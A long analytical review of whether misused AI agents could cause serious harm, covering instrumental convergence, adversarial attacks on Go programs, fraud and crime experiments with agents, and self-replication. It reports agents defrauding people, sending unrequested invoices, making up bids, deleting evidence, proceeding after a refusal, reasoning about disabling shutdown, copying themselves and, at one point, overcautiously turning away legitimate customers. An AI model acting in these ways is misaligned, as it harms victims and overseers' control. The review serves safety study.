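The three researchers helped design the system they were testing, although they registered their plans in advance and published the data. Their town was also much easier to guard than the real world, because its crimes were a fixed set of actions, such as punching, stealing and arson, and the agents could not attack the check itself. The check couldn't detect whether a permitted message was misleading, so it would not have stopped a fraud carried out only through messages. Unless a bottleneck is closed completely, it protects people only from harms that somebody can recognise there.

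### Why a harmless goal may lead to seeking resources

Some resources are useful for nearly every route to nearly every goal. Bostrom argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably pursue many of the same subgoals, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed staying in operation, keeping the same goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

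Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The goal harms nobody, but like making paperclips it has no stopping point, so the AI has a reason to acquire as many computers as it can. People might switch it off or take the computers back, so it may also have a reason to remove them as a threat.

An agent doesn't need to fear death to have a reason to resist being stopped. Suppose an agent will earn $1 million if it runs for a year, but there is a 20 percent chance that its owner will switch it off tomorrow, in which case it will earn nothing. Its expected earnings are $800,000. If it could disable the switch at no cost or risk, they would rise to $1 million. An agent that maximises expected earnings would therefore disable the switch, even if nobody had mentioned survival in its instructions.

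If the thesis is right, defenders may be able to limit an agent by cutting off a resource that every route to its goal requires, such as computing power. But a capable agent would probably try to secure its own supply before anyone could cut it off.

### Objections to that inference

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, suppose the agent has a 30 percent chance of being caught tampering with the off switch, and its owner would then shut it down for good. The agent could expect to earn $700,000 by tampering and $800,000 by leaving the switch alone. This objection is strongest when people are good at detecting tampering. If the chance of being caught falls below 20 percent, the agent can expect to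 earn more by tampering.

He also points out that some goals give an agent almost no reason to gather power. If an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving its own intelligence would delay the delivery. This is the kind of closed-ended goal that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung described.

Gallow tests the thesis more generally by imagining a superintelligent agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires. He finds that rationality would make the agent somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. He concludes that these results at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

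Random desires are a poor model of misuse, though, because the person misusing the AI chooses its goal. If a user tells an agent to make them as rich as possible, the instruction itself gives the agent a reason to acquire resources, so no general theory of rationality is needed to supply one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

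- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise have several values that limit one another. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

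An answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do with tools. But *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that agents took power-seeking actions or related shortcuts in only 5.1 percent of tests, though the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher when the honest route was blocked than in the ordinary version of the tasks. For misuse, the main problem with Thorstad's reply is that "by any means" is an instruction to set the other values aside. The reply still holds if the model keeps those values despite the instruction, but it fails if the user can train them away.

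Thorstad also criticises the theorems that researchers use to support the thesis. In the best known, Alexander Turner and colleagues count the ways of assigning rewards to outcomes that would lead an agent to keep its options open. As a simplified example, if an agent can end up in any of six states, one of which is being shut down, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will avoid shutdown five times out of six. Thorstad replies that developers don't assign goals at random. Similarly, most people don't rob strangers, even though there are many ways to rob a stranger and only a few to help her.

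He adds that the same counting could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with 95 connected states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. In 95 cases out of 100, its favourite state would then be one of these. If a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour in either case.

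Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis that they will. He proves that, under several reasonable definitions of power, an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less. But he also shows that no definition can rank every pair of situations by power without some information about the agent's goals.

Which of two kinds of power is greater can depend on what the agent wants. For example, with four possible outcomes, the first kind might let the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second might let it raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first, because it is then certain to be satisfied instead of having a five in six chance. An agent that wants only one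 outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of one half instead of one third.

Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. That chance would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a lot to try. The thesis is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do in a world with many powerful rivals.

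Two narrower objections concern the logic of the thesis. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent has no general need to preserve its goals, because failing to take the means to a goal is irrational only while the agent still has that goal. A natural reply is that an agent working towards a future result would see that dropping the goal makes the result less likely, and so would keep the goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support its conclusions about danger.

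In cases of misuse, the objections weaken the claim that an agent would seek total power more than the claim that it would seek money and try to keep running. A fraudster's agent might do both of those things without coming close to disempowering humanity.

### Two replies to the problem of endless patches

In a comment on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano agreed with much of the argument but saw the story of the happiness AI mainly as an argument against one kind of design. He thought a system that maximises something and has a list of exceptions for bad solutions is "totally doomed", so sensible designers are unlikely to build one. He argued that if people can't define what they want, they should build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition.

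The entry's author replied that the real disagreement with Christiano might be about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano favoured agents that choose the actions people would approve of, but the author suspected that these would also turn out to involve maximisation of this kind once somebody worked out the details. If so, they could share the weakness that Wentworth saw in training on human feedback.

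Stuart Armstrong, who also researches AI safety, proposed that an AI should learn from what the patches have in common. He imagined a cleaning robot that rushes and breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so next time it breaks a blue one, and the owner has to keep adding colors to the list. Armstrong suggested that the robot should instead infer from the patches that it must not break vases at all. With enough varied examples, an AI might also infer restrictions that no one had written down, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

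This might work, because modern neural networks often learn simple patterns that extend to new examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about vases of one colour. But the simplest pattern may be the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the goal "get the button pressed" fits every reward it has received. Armstrong himself asked whether an AI could learn the right restrictions without also learning to manipulate the people who set them.

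Both replies assume that whoever controls the agent wants it to behave well. They can still help against a malicious user if a company controls the model, because a chatbot's user supplies the goal without designing the system that pursues it. If the company has trained the model to apply a general rule against fraud, the user can't remove the rule just by describing a new fraud, though a jailbreak might get around it.

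The general rule and Christiano's advice about sensible design help much less with an open-weight model. Someone who wants money by any means can retrain the model to drop the rule, and has no reason to follow the advice. Banks, police and software companies are then in the position of the programmers in the happiness story, adding one prohibition after another, except that they didn't design the agent and can't edit its goal even at the beginning.

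The defenders could still use Armstrong's idea in their own systems. A bank's fraud detector might learn what a hundred past frauds have in common and use that to recognise a new kind. This would work only if a machine can learn a general defence from examples of past attacks, which researchers have tested in a much simpler setting.

### Repairing Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Programs have played it better than any human since the late 2010s. Researchers then trained an otherwise weak program that could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97 percent of games. The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds KataGo's stones in a large ring. KataGo still calculates a high chance of winning even after its position is lost. A human amateur can learn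 this trick, called the cyclic attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. Most of the team worked at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. Go should have favoured the defenders, since the programs were already far better than people, the rules limit the moves available each turn, and everybody agrees on what counts as winning.

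The first defence was to include positions from cyclic attacks in KataGo's training. KataGo's developer had already started doing this, and the researchers tested the resulting versions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker to beat the program and then trained the program to beat that attacker. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the whole board at once, in case the older type had trouble recognising large rings.

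The two defences that trained on attacks worked well against the attacks used in training. The first defended program never lost to the original attacker. The second, after its nine rounds, lost a low single-digit percentage of games to attacks it had already seen. The researchers then trained new attackers against each program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's search per move | Attacker's wins |
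|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in training, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Examples in training, May 2024 version | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
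| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The third column gives roughly how many moves the program evaluates before choosing one. Even at 512, KataGo plays better than any human. More search usually helped the defender, as in the drop from 81 to 4 percent. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's own summary, gives a similar drop from 65 to 27 percent for the December 2023 version.

The "gift" attack was a different trick. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. Most of the other successful attacks were new forms of the cyclic attack. They changed the shape of the ring or the stones inside it, but a human who understood the original could have stopped them about as easily. So, at least with these training methods, the programs had not learned the general rule that Armstrong hoped a machine would infer from its patches.

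This result also complicates Arbital's third precondition. A Go program has an exact definition of winning, as a chess program does, but its developers still needed one patch after another. An exact goal doesn't prevent this if the system misjudges which positions lead to a win.

The experiments also partly support the defenders. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, says that stopping any fixed attack was "quick and easy". During the nine rounds, the researchers used 18 times as much computing power to find attacks as to repair the program. Tseng and colleagues thought a program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and the separately trained attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat.

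The attackers could also practise against a copy of the program that never changed and lose as many games as they liked without anyone noticing, which criminals often cannot do. A bank can close an account after the first suspicious transfer and change its checks the same day. The Go results apply more directly to software and open-weight models, which an attacker can copy and study in private. The researchers suggested that defences that update during an attack might do better, but did not test any.

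Later work has also reduced weaknesses without removing them. Tseng's team reported that a hybrid Go network, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust to cyclic positions but still vulnerable. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking language model and a defending one together. This cut the success rate of one established jailbreaking method from 45 to 7.2 percent, and that of another, which was not the defence's main focus, from 61.6 to 25.3 percent.

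*AutoDojo* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. It argues that a detector which looks for malicious text remains at a disadvantage even after retraining, because the attacker can adapt to the new version and "always moves last". The defences that held up best instead restricted where the agent could get the information it passed to its tools, which made rewording the attack much less useful.

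## What AI agents do when they are given a broad goal

In April 2023, somebody told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched the web and posted on social media, but got little further. This showed that people will give an agent such an instruction, and that the agents of the time could not carry it out. It is poor evidence about later agents, which can work for days without help, writing software, sending emails and spending money.

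Researchers have learned more from a milder broad goal, making money, because a bank balance shows how well an agent is doing. Their experiments bear on whether an agent is willing to use harmful means to reach its goal, and separately on whether it is able to make those means work. For example, an agent that sends a stranger a false invoice is willing, but it hasn't shown that it is able unless somebody pays.

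### Businesses that start losing money

Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when the businesses they run for profit begin to fail. Their position paper, *Claude Coke*, comes from ETH Zurich and appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It notes that software such as OpenClaw now lets anyone set an agent to work with a one-line goal.

The researchers first had agents run companies in a simulated supply chain, where ordinary coordination failures could make a company lose money. They then recorded which tools the agents used to recover the losses. Finally, they tested whether agents that operate a web browser would complete a purchase at a simulated checkout when the page hid the illegal context.

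Over 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions, many of the businesses went bankrupt. Hollbeck and colleagues found that the pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose and how often. The ways to recover were often harmful, such as activities on the dark web. The decisions within a run are not independent, because an early loss affects everything that follows, and each run contains about 900 decisions on average. The effective sample size for estimating how often a business turns to crime is therefore closer to 58 than to 53,000.

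In this design, the user asks only for profit, and the agent has a reason to use a harmful tool only after it starts losing money. A filter that reads the user's instruction would therefore find nothing to refuse. The checkout experiment points to another gap. If one agent decides to buy something illegal and passes the order to a second agent that sees only an item number and a price, the second agent may complete the purchase even if it has excellent training against crime.

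In December 2026 the team repeated the experiments with 16 newer models. Two had been "abliterated", meaning altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Tests of misuse that include only models with their refusals intact leave out the versions a criminal might prefer.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) measured the effect of financial pressure in a much simpler setting, where agents choose which memes to publish. When the researchers told the agents that their economic survival was at stake, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that the models expect edgy content to pay, and pressure pushes them towards the option with the highest possible return. The most capable models also mentioned the harm far less often in their reasoning, though they kept choosing harmful memes. A company that monitors its agents by reading their reasoning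 might therefore see fewer signs of harm when the pressure is greatest.

Agents given a broad goal may pursue it by harmful methods that people already know. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran the firms in a simulated economy. Some of them responded to performance targets by arranging circular trades, in which firms sell to one another so that their revenue rises although no more goods reach real customers. According to the paper, accountants already know these schemes from human fraud. If agents under pressure mostly rediscover old frauds, an auditor who knows those frauds can recognise many of them without predicting which one an agent will choose.

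### A vending machine and a bank balance

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has tested many models on a longer task. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent runs a vending machine business for about a simulated year and tries to maximise its bank balance. It has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices.

The agents in the original *Vending-Bench* (2025) often failed because they lost track of what was happening. One agent decided that its business had failed and that a daily $2 charge was automated theft. It produced crime statistics showing $24 stolen and the remaining $476 "under attack", while the simulation kept prompting it to continue its mission. Another forgot how to use its tools and typed the commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages. A third believed it had no money when it still had about half of its starting balance. Agents this unreliable would have been of little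 use to a criminal, even if they were willing to help.

By April 2026 the researchers could compare 20 commercial models over a full simulated year, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported. Eugene Soltes said the agents reproduced "the same myopic and biased behaviors we associate with people". In August, Claude Opus 5 set a record on the test while making up bids from suppliers, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

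Human traders also practise small deceptions like these, and the scoring gave the agent no reason to avoid them. When it didn't pay a refund, it kept the money. In a real shop, the customer might complain, leave a bad review or ask the bank to reverse the payment, and a supplier who discovered a false bid might stop selling to the agent. The simulation may therefore make dishonesty look more profitable than it is. TechRepublic also cautions that the result doesn't prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business. Still, in the roughly eighteen months since 2025, agents have gone from losing track of a small business to running one at a record profit, and the agent that set the record was still dishonest.

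### Agents with real money

Two experiments in 2026 let agents deal with the public. In August, the company Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer, an email address, a bank account and a way to take payments. It told them, "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that after 72 hours the agents had sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one of them had paid itself.

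The behavior of the agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 is close to a textbook case of the nearest unblocked strategy. The agent set up a service that checked computer code for problems and emailed the owners of public projects. When it reached the email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to another provider and sent 113 more messages, until that provider temporarily blocked it too. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails anyone who receives an invoice, so it sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to people who had not ordered anything. Each invoice was for between $49 and $599. An agent running on Grok 4.5 found the same way around its own email limit and sent invoices for another $81.

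The email limits restricted how many messages the agents could send, and the agents switched to invoices, which were worse because a recipient can lose money as well as time to an unwanted invoice. The Qwen agent considered whether an invoice that nobody had asked for was too aggressive, but reasoned that these people had already received a free check, so billing them for a deeper one was a legitimate sales action. It still accepted that some ways of making money are wrong, but described its own action in terms that made it acceptable. A general rule against fraud, of the kind Armstrong hoped an AI could learn, fails in this case if the agent doesn't classify its action as fraud.

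Bottleneck Labs quickly halted the run and cancelled every invoice after recipients complained. All the money would have had to pass through one payment account, which the experimenters controlled. A criminal running the same agent would not have halted it, so the payment company would have had to act instead.

The agents weren't good at making money, and most of them spent much of their time asleep, one for more than 40 hours in a row. The experiment cost about $2,800 for model use and $360 in other spending, or about $450 per agent on average. The Qwen agent's invoices averaged $247, so payment from just two of the 50 recipients would have covered an average agent's costs. Even an agent that fails completely can therefore be fairly close to a profitable fraud.

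Andon Labs ran the other experiment from 30 November 2026, with three of the newest models. Each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The rules were stricter: the agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money.

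| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | Made 21 requests for human help and turned away paying customers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | Refused to enter a false birth date |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | Twice entered made-up birth dates and promised things it did not have |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it rejected a Santa actor who was available in time. Fable made most of the $825.91 in revenue, largely from building permit reports and funeral programmes, but spent more than it earned on advertising and other costs. The losses would have been larger if they had included the cost of running the models. Andon Labs concluded that the best models could not yet run a profitable business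 by themselves, although they were getting close.

The agents in this experiment behaved much better than those in August, but it is hard to say why. They were different models, and a rule against contacting strangers removed the method that had caused most of the trouble. The agents were not told to ignore the law in either experiment, so the results are better evidence about an ordinary user who wants money than about a misuser who says "by any means". The results do show that current agents find it difficult to make money at all, even with real accounts and real customers, and that the most profitable agent did almost nothing.

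### Refusing a crime and punishing it

Defenders can try to prevent a harmful act or penalize it afterwards. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared the two approaches in their simulated town of ten Grok agents. Each agent had 39 tools, four of which let it commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. In their second study, the researchers ran the town five times under each set of rules, for three simulated days each time, and agents received a reward for committing crimes.

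| Rules | Crimes in five runs | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None enforced | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, with uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, with certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Refusal before the act | 0 | 0 |

When proof was uncertain, a report was as likely to lead to punishment as police in New South Wales are to clear up the same kind of crime. A signed record of every action provided the proof in cases where it was certain.

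One agent, Anchor, had a character description that asked it to "manufacture productive conflict", including physical confrontations. It committed about 90 percent of all the crimes in this study. Punishment didn't deter Anchor, because it reasoned that being reported was more of the conflict it had been asked to create. The other agents committed fewer crimes when there was punishment.

Anyone who misuses an agent also chooses its goal, so Anchor is more relevant to misuse than its better-behaved neighbours. A penalty changes a goal-seeking agent's plans only if it makes the goal harder to reach. A fine would set back an agent whose goal is to make money, but it might not affect one whose goal is destruction.

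Punishment had not been tested fairly, because victims could report a crime only by walking to the police station, and few did. The researchers therefore ran a third study in which agents could report from anywhere. The share of crimes reported rose to about a third. Over five two-day runs, there were 154 crimes with uncertain proof and 118 with certain proof.

Offenders still gained from intimidation on average, by the researchers' rough calculation. Each act gave the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. If a third of crimes were reported and every report was proven, the expected penalty was 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points, which left an average gain of 11. Victims would have had to report at least 38 percent of crimes to remove that gain. When proof was uncertain, only about 49 percent of reports of intimidation succeeded, so victims would have had to report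 78 percent. Victims also had a reason not to report, because offenders attacked the agents who had reported them.

In these figures, refusing crimes beforehand looks far better than punishing them, but the study only partly tests the substitution argument. In an earlier set of runs, the researchers allowed each crime up to a limit based on Australian crime rates and refused any beyond it. In one run, with limits at 30 times those rates, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. This fits the substitution argument, which implies that agents will switch methods when defenders block one and leave a similar one open, but it happened in only one run and may be unusual.

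The agents kept trying even when the check refused all four crimes, and Anchor alone made 109 of the 124 attempts in the first two studies. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure whether a blocked agent did more harm by permitted means, such as misleading another agent or persuading several to act against one. The result shows that an agent can't substitute one listed crime for another when defenders have blocked them all, but not what it would do if it could look for harmful acts that nobody had listed.

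In a further study, researchers tested what happens when the organisation that runs the check is dishonest. They divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the town. When the host let its own agents' crimes through and deleted them from the log, the town had 71 crimes over five runs. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints about these crimes but upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. When every organisation checked the others' actions, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions. In misuse, the person who runs the agent is the dishonest party, so a check that person controls offers no protection.

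All these comparisons involve only three to five runs per condition, and the results varied greatly between runs. With no rules enforced, for example, the three runs in the first study had between 0 and 33 crimes. The difference between zero crimes and hundreds is convincing, but smaller differences, such as 260 versus 267, could easily be chance.

### How the wording affects the result

*When Agents Collude* (2026) contains three versions of the instructions for a team of trading agents, which differ in how ruthless they sound. In the neutral version, the agents' job is to manage shares in the company's interest. In the second, their only purpose is to maximise returns, and the company will judge them only by profit. The ruthless version adds that they are "allowed and encouraged to take any measures", even measures people would normally consider unethical. Only this last version comes close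 to the instruction that defines this kind of misuse. A test with neutral wording can show that an agent is dangerous even without encouragement, but a good result is little evidence that the agent would behave well if a user encouraged it to take any measures.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared differently worded instructions for AI agents in a trading simulation. The instructions asked agents to seek good returns within the rules, to make the maximum profit, or to make a profit while avoiding detection. Agents started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days. A program checked every order and rejected any that broke a rule or that the agent didn't have the money or shares to carry out.

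The program rejected 8.9 percent of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5 percent from Claude Fable and 18.9 percent from Kimi K3. All three models had higher rejection rates when told to maximize profit than when told to seek returns within the rules. Telling the agents to avoid detection had no consistent effect, but giving them an aggressive personality made a clearer difference. Astra's rate was 14.6 percent with an aggressive personality and 3.2 percent with a conservative one. These comparisons used different price histories, so the wording may not be the only cause.

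An agent can have an order rejected without intending to break a rule. The instructions left out some information that agents needed to follow the rules, such as how many of their shares they had bought that day. In one trace from an older model, the agent correctly noted that the price had risen by 15.4 percent and that the daily limit was 10 percent, but it tried to sell at that price anyway and stated that the order complied with every rule. This looks more like confusion than defiance. A low rate can also mislead, because an agent that places no orders can't break a trading rule. Astra placed no orders in about 42 percent of its sessions, with the conditions weighted equally.

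Some experiments go further and order the agent to do something illegal. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times on a scenario in which a company's chief executive tells an agent to get rid of evidence of fraud and violent crime. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Grok-4 obeyed in half of the runs. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 refused, and Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. This is a bounded task, since the executive names the act, but it shows that obedience varies widely between models.

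Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found power-seeking and related shortcuts at an average rate of 5.1 percent across models. According to AI Beat (2026), two Gemini models produced two thirds of the 86 cases, at rates of about 17 percent each, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Such an average is a poor guide to misuse, because a person looking for an agent that breaks rules can try several models and keep one that does.

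Even the models with perfect scores may still break the rules occasionally. Each model took 168 tests, and a model that breaks the rules 1 percent of the time would have an 18 percent chance of passing them all. That model would have a 63 percent chance of breaking a rule at least once during a long job with 100 similar opportunities, so a small rate matters more for an agent that works for weeks than for one that answers a question.

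### When the test supplies the harmful act

In many simulations, agents choose from a list of actions, and the list can affect the result as much as the agent does. *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,400 simulations with 12 models of the time. In some of them, the agent had full authority to make decisions for a country at war and chose among a small set of actions, only one of which was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. Another AI model described what happened next, and the researchers set it to report bad outcomes about three quarters of the time. They also prevented the agent from fully achieving its task by harmless means. In most cases, agents took the catastrophic action in 13 to 99 percent of runs, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused to in the war scenarios.

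These rates need to be compared with chance. The war scenarios offered 13 actions, one of them a catastrophic strike, and a run lasted up to 30 rounds, ending if the agent launched the strike. An agent with no goal that chose completely at random would avoid the strike with a probability of 12/13 in any one round and (12/13)^30, or about 9 percent, over all 30. It would therefore launch the strike in about 91 percent of runs.

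The models' choices were not random, and they gave reasons for them. But a high rate of choosing such an act from a short list doesn't by itself show that an agent would seek it out in a world with thousands of alternatives. The stronger finding is that some agents asked a superior for permission, were refused and went ahead anyway, which the short list can't explain.

The same caution applies to *Claude Coke*, which made harmful tools available to agents in financial trouble. The experiment tests whether an agent will use a criminal service it is offered. This is realistic, since such services exist and an agent with a browser might come across them. The invoices in the Bottleneck Labs experiment are better evidence on whether an agent would discover or invent a crime by itself, because nobody had given the Qwen agent a tool for billing strangers. It had an ordinary payment account and found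 that harmful use for it.

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test, which could distort the results. An agent that thinks researchers are watching might behave unusually well, or it might reason that a simulated theft harms nobody and behave worse than it would with real victims. Similarly, Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not count the crimes in their town as failures of the model, because the agents were making moves in a game.

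Researchers can partly check for this by changing what they tell the agent. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), they repeatedly offered agents in a competitive game a secret tool for cooperating against the other players. With one offer, they told the agent that the game was a simulation in which no real players came to harm. With another, they told it that using the tool amounted to cheating opponents who trusted it to play fairly. If an agent accepts the first offer and refuses the second, its decision depends on whether it thinks the harm is real. Wiedermann-Möller's team similarly varied whether the agent was being observed. Experiments with real customers avoid much of the problem, but researchers could not ethically use them to test a severe crime.

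### Willing agents that succeed or fail

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured AI agents' willingness and ability to commit online fraud in the same experiment. It simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them AI agents. The fraudsters were instructed to deceive as many users as possible into sending money, but could decide how to do it and whether to work together. For example, they might attract attention with public posts, win a user's trust in private messages and then ask for a payment.

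Llama 3.1 405B often declined to act, but the other models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a refusal rate of 0.3 percent. The results still varied greatly because the models differed in their ability to carry out a fraud.

| Model behind the fraudsters | Private conversations that ended in fraud | Users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
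| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 76.5% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |

Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 refused at similar rates, but DeepSeek-R1 defrauded about twenty times as many users, a difference that measuring only refusals would have missed. It also defrauded more than twice as many as Claude Sonnet 4, even though Claude was more persuasive in private. According to Ren and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 reached more people by promoting its scams in public and using its accomplices to make them more visible. Defenders who interrupted only private conversations, or only public posts, might therefore affect some agents more than others.

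More capable models generally did better at fraud, so the weakness of current agents may limit the harm from misuse more than their values do. The 15 businesses that lost money in Andon Labs' experiment suggest that this weakness still limits harm when agents pursue open-ended commercial goals. It already offers less protection on some narrower tasks, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed.

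Fraud also succeeded more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1's success rate in private conversations rose from 10.8 percent at 5 rounds to 60.2 percent at 40. A platform that ended suspicious conversations early might prevent many frauds without understanding any particular scam. Adding simple warnings to the private chats worked less reliably. The fraudsters could adapt to them, and those running on DeepSeek-V3 succeeded more often than before.

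The victims in this simulation were copies of one AI model, Qwen 2.5 32B, with different ages and personalities. Real people may be harder to fool, since they can call a relative or lose interest, or easier to fool when they are lonely or frightened. The fraudsters had no tools outside the social network, so they could not build a fake bank website, imitate a voice on the phone or move the stolen money. The experiment therefore measures only what they could achieve by persuasion.

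## Whether a misused agent could grow beyond anyone's power to stop it

A society can survive an agent that defrauds people or breaks into computers. To ruin a society, an agent would have to become too powerful or widespread to stop, or do something irreversible before anyone stopped it. Most malicious users would start with little more than an account or a rented computer. To become that hard to stop, their agent would probably need money, computing power, copies of itself, human helpers and access to the physical world. Researchers have tested whether agents can acquire some of these separately, but nobody has shown an agent acquiring all of them.

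### The threshold between spreading and dying out

An agent that runs on one computer stops when somebody switches that computer off. If it can start copies elsewhere, defenders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear.

Suppose each copy creates b new copies a week on average, and defenders remove a fraction d of the copies each week. The number of copies is then multiplied by 1 + b − d every week, so N₀ copies become N₀(1 + b − d)^t after t weeks. The table shows what happens to 100 copies if b is 0.5.

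| Share removed each week | Weekly change | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +10% | About 14,000 |
| 45% | +5% | About 1,300 |
| 50% | None | 100 |
| 55% | −5% | 7 |
| 60% | −10% | None |

The outcome depends on whether defenders remove copies of the agent at a higher rate (d) than the agent creates them (b). Defenders don't have to find every copy, and when the two rates are close, a fairly small increase in d turns growth into decline. They can raise d by detecting copies and disconnecting the machines faster. The rate b depends mostly on how capable the agent is, though defenders can lower it somewhat by securing the machines it might use. A better model might create copies faster and hide them better, so an outbreak that was dying out could start to grow again.

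Luck matters a lot while there are few copies. Suppose each copy has a 50 percent chance each week of founding one new copy, and defenders have a separate 40 percent chance of removing it. The population grows 10 percent a week on average, but a single starting copy and all its descendants have a two in three chance of eventually dying out. With ten starting copies, the chance that all of them and their descendants die out is only about 2 percent. An agent that escapes by accident might therefore die out by chance. A misuser can make this less likely by releasing many copies at once.

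Growth also slows when suitable computers run out. Suppose only 10,000 computers can run the agent, and b falls in proportion to the share the agent already occupies. With 40 percent of copies removed each week, the population stops growing at 2,000, because by then each copy makes only 0.4 new ones a week. Whether 2,000 or 14,000 copies would be dangerous depends on what they can do. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers without coming close to causing ruin.

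### Agents that copy themselves

Researchers at Fudan University have tested whether agents can make working copies of themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024) reported that one model succeeded in five of ten trials and another in nine of ten. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 models that anyone could download. They gave each model ordinary tools for operating a computer and told it to replicate itself on a second machine. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered a greeting.

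Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded in seven. One of the eleven was small enough to run on a good personal computer. Ten trials are too few to show that the other models can't succeed, since a model with a 20 percent chance of success per trial would fail all ten about 11 percent of the time.

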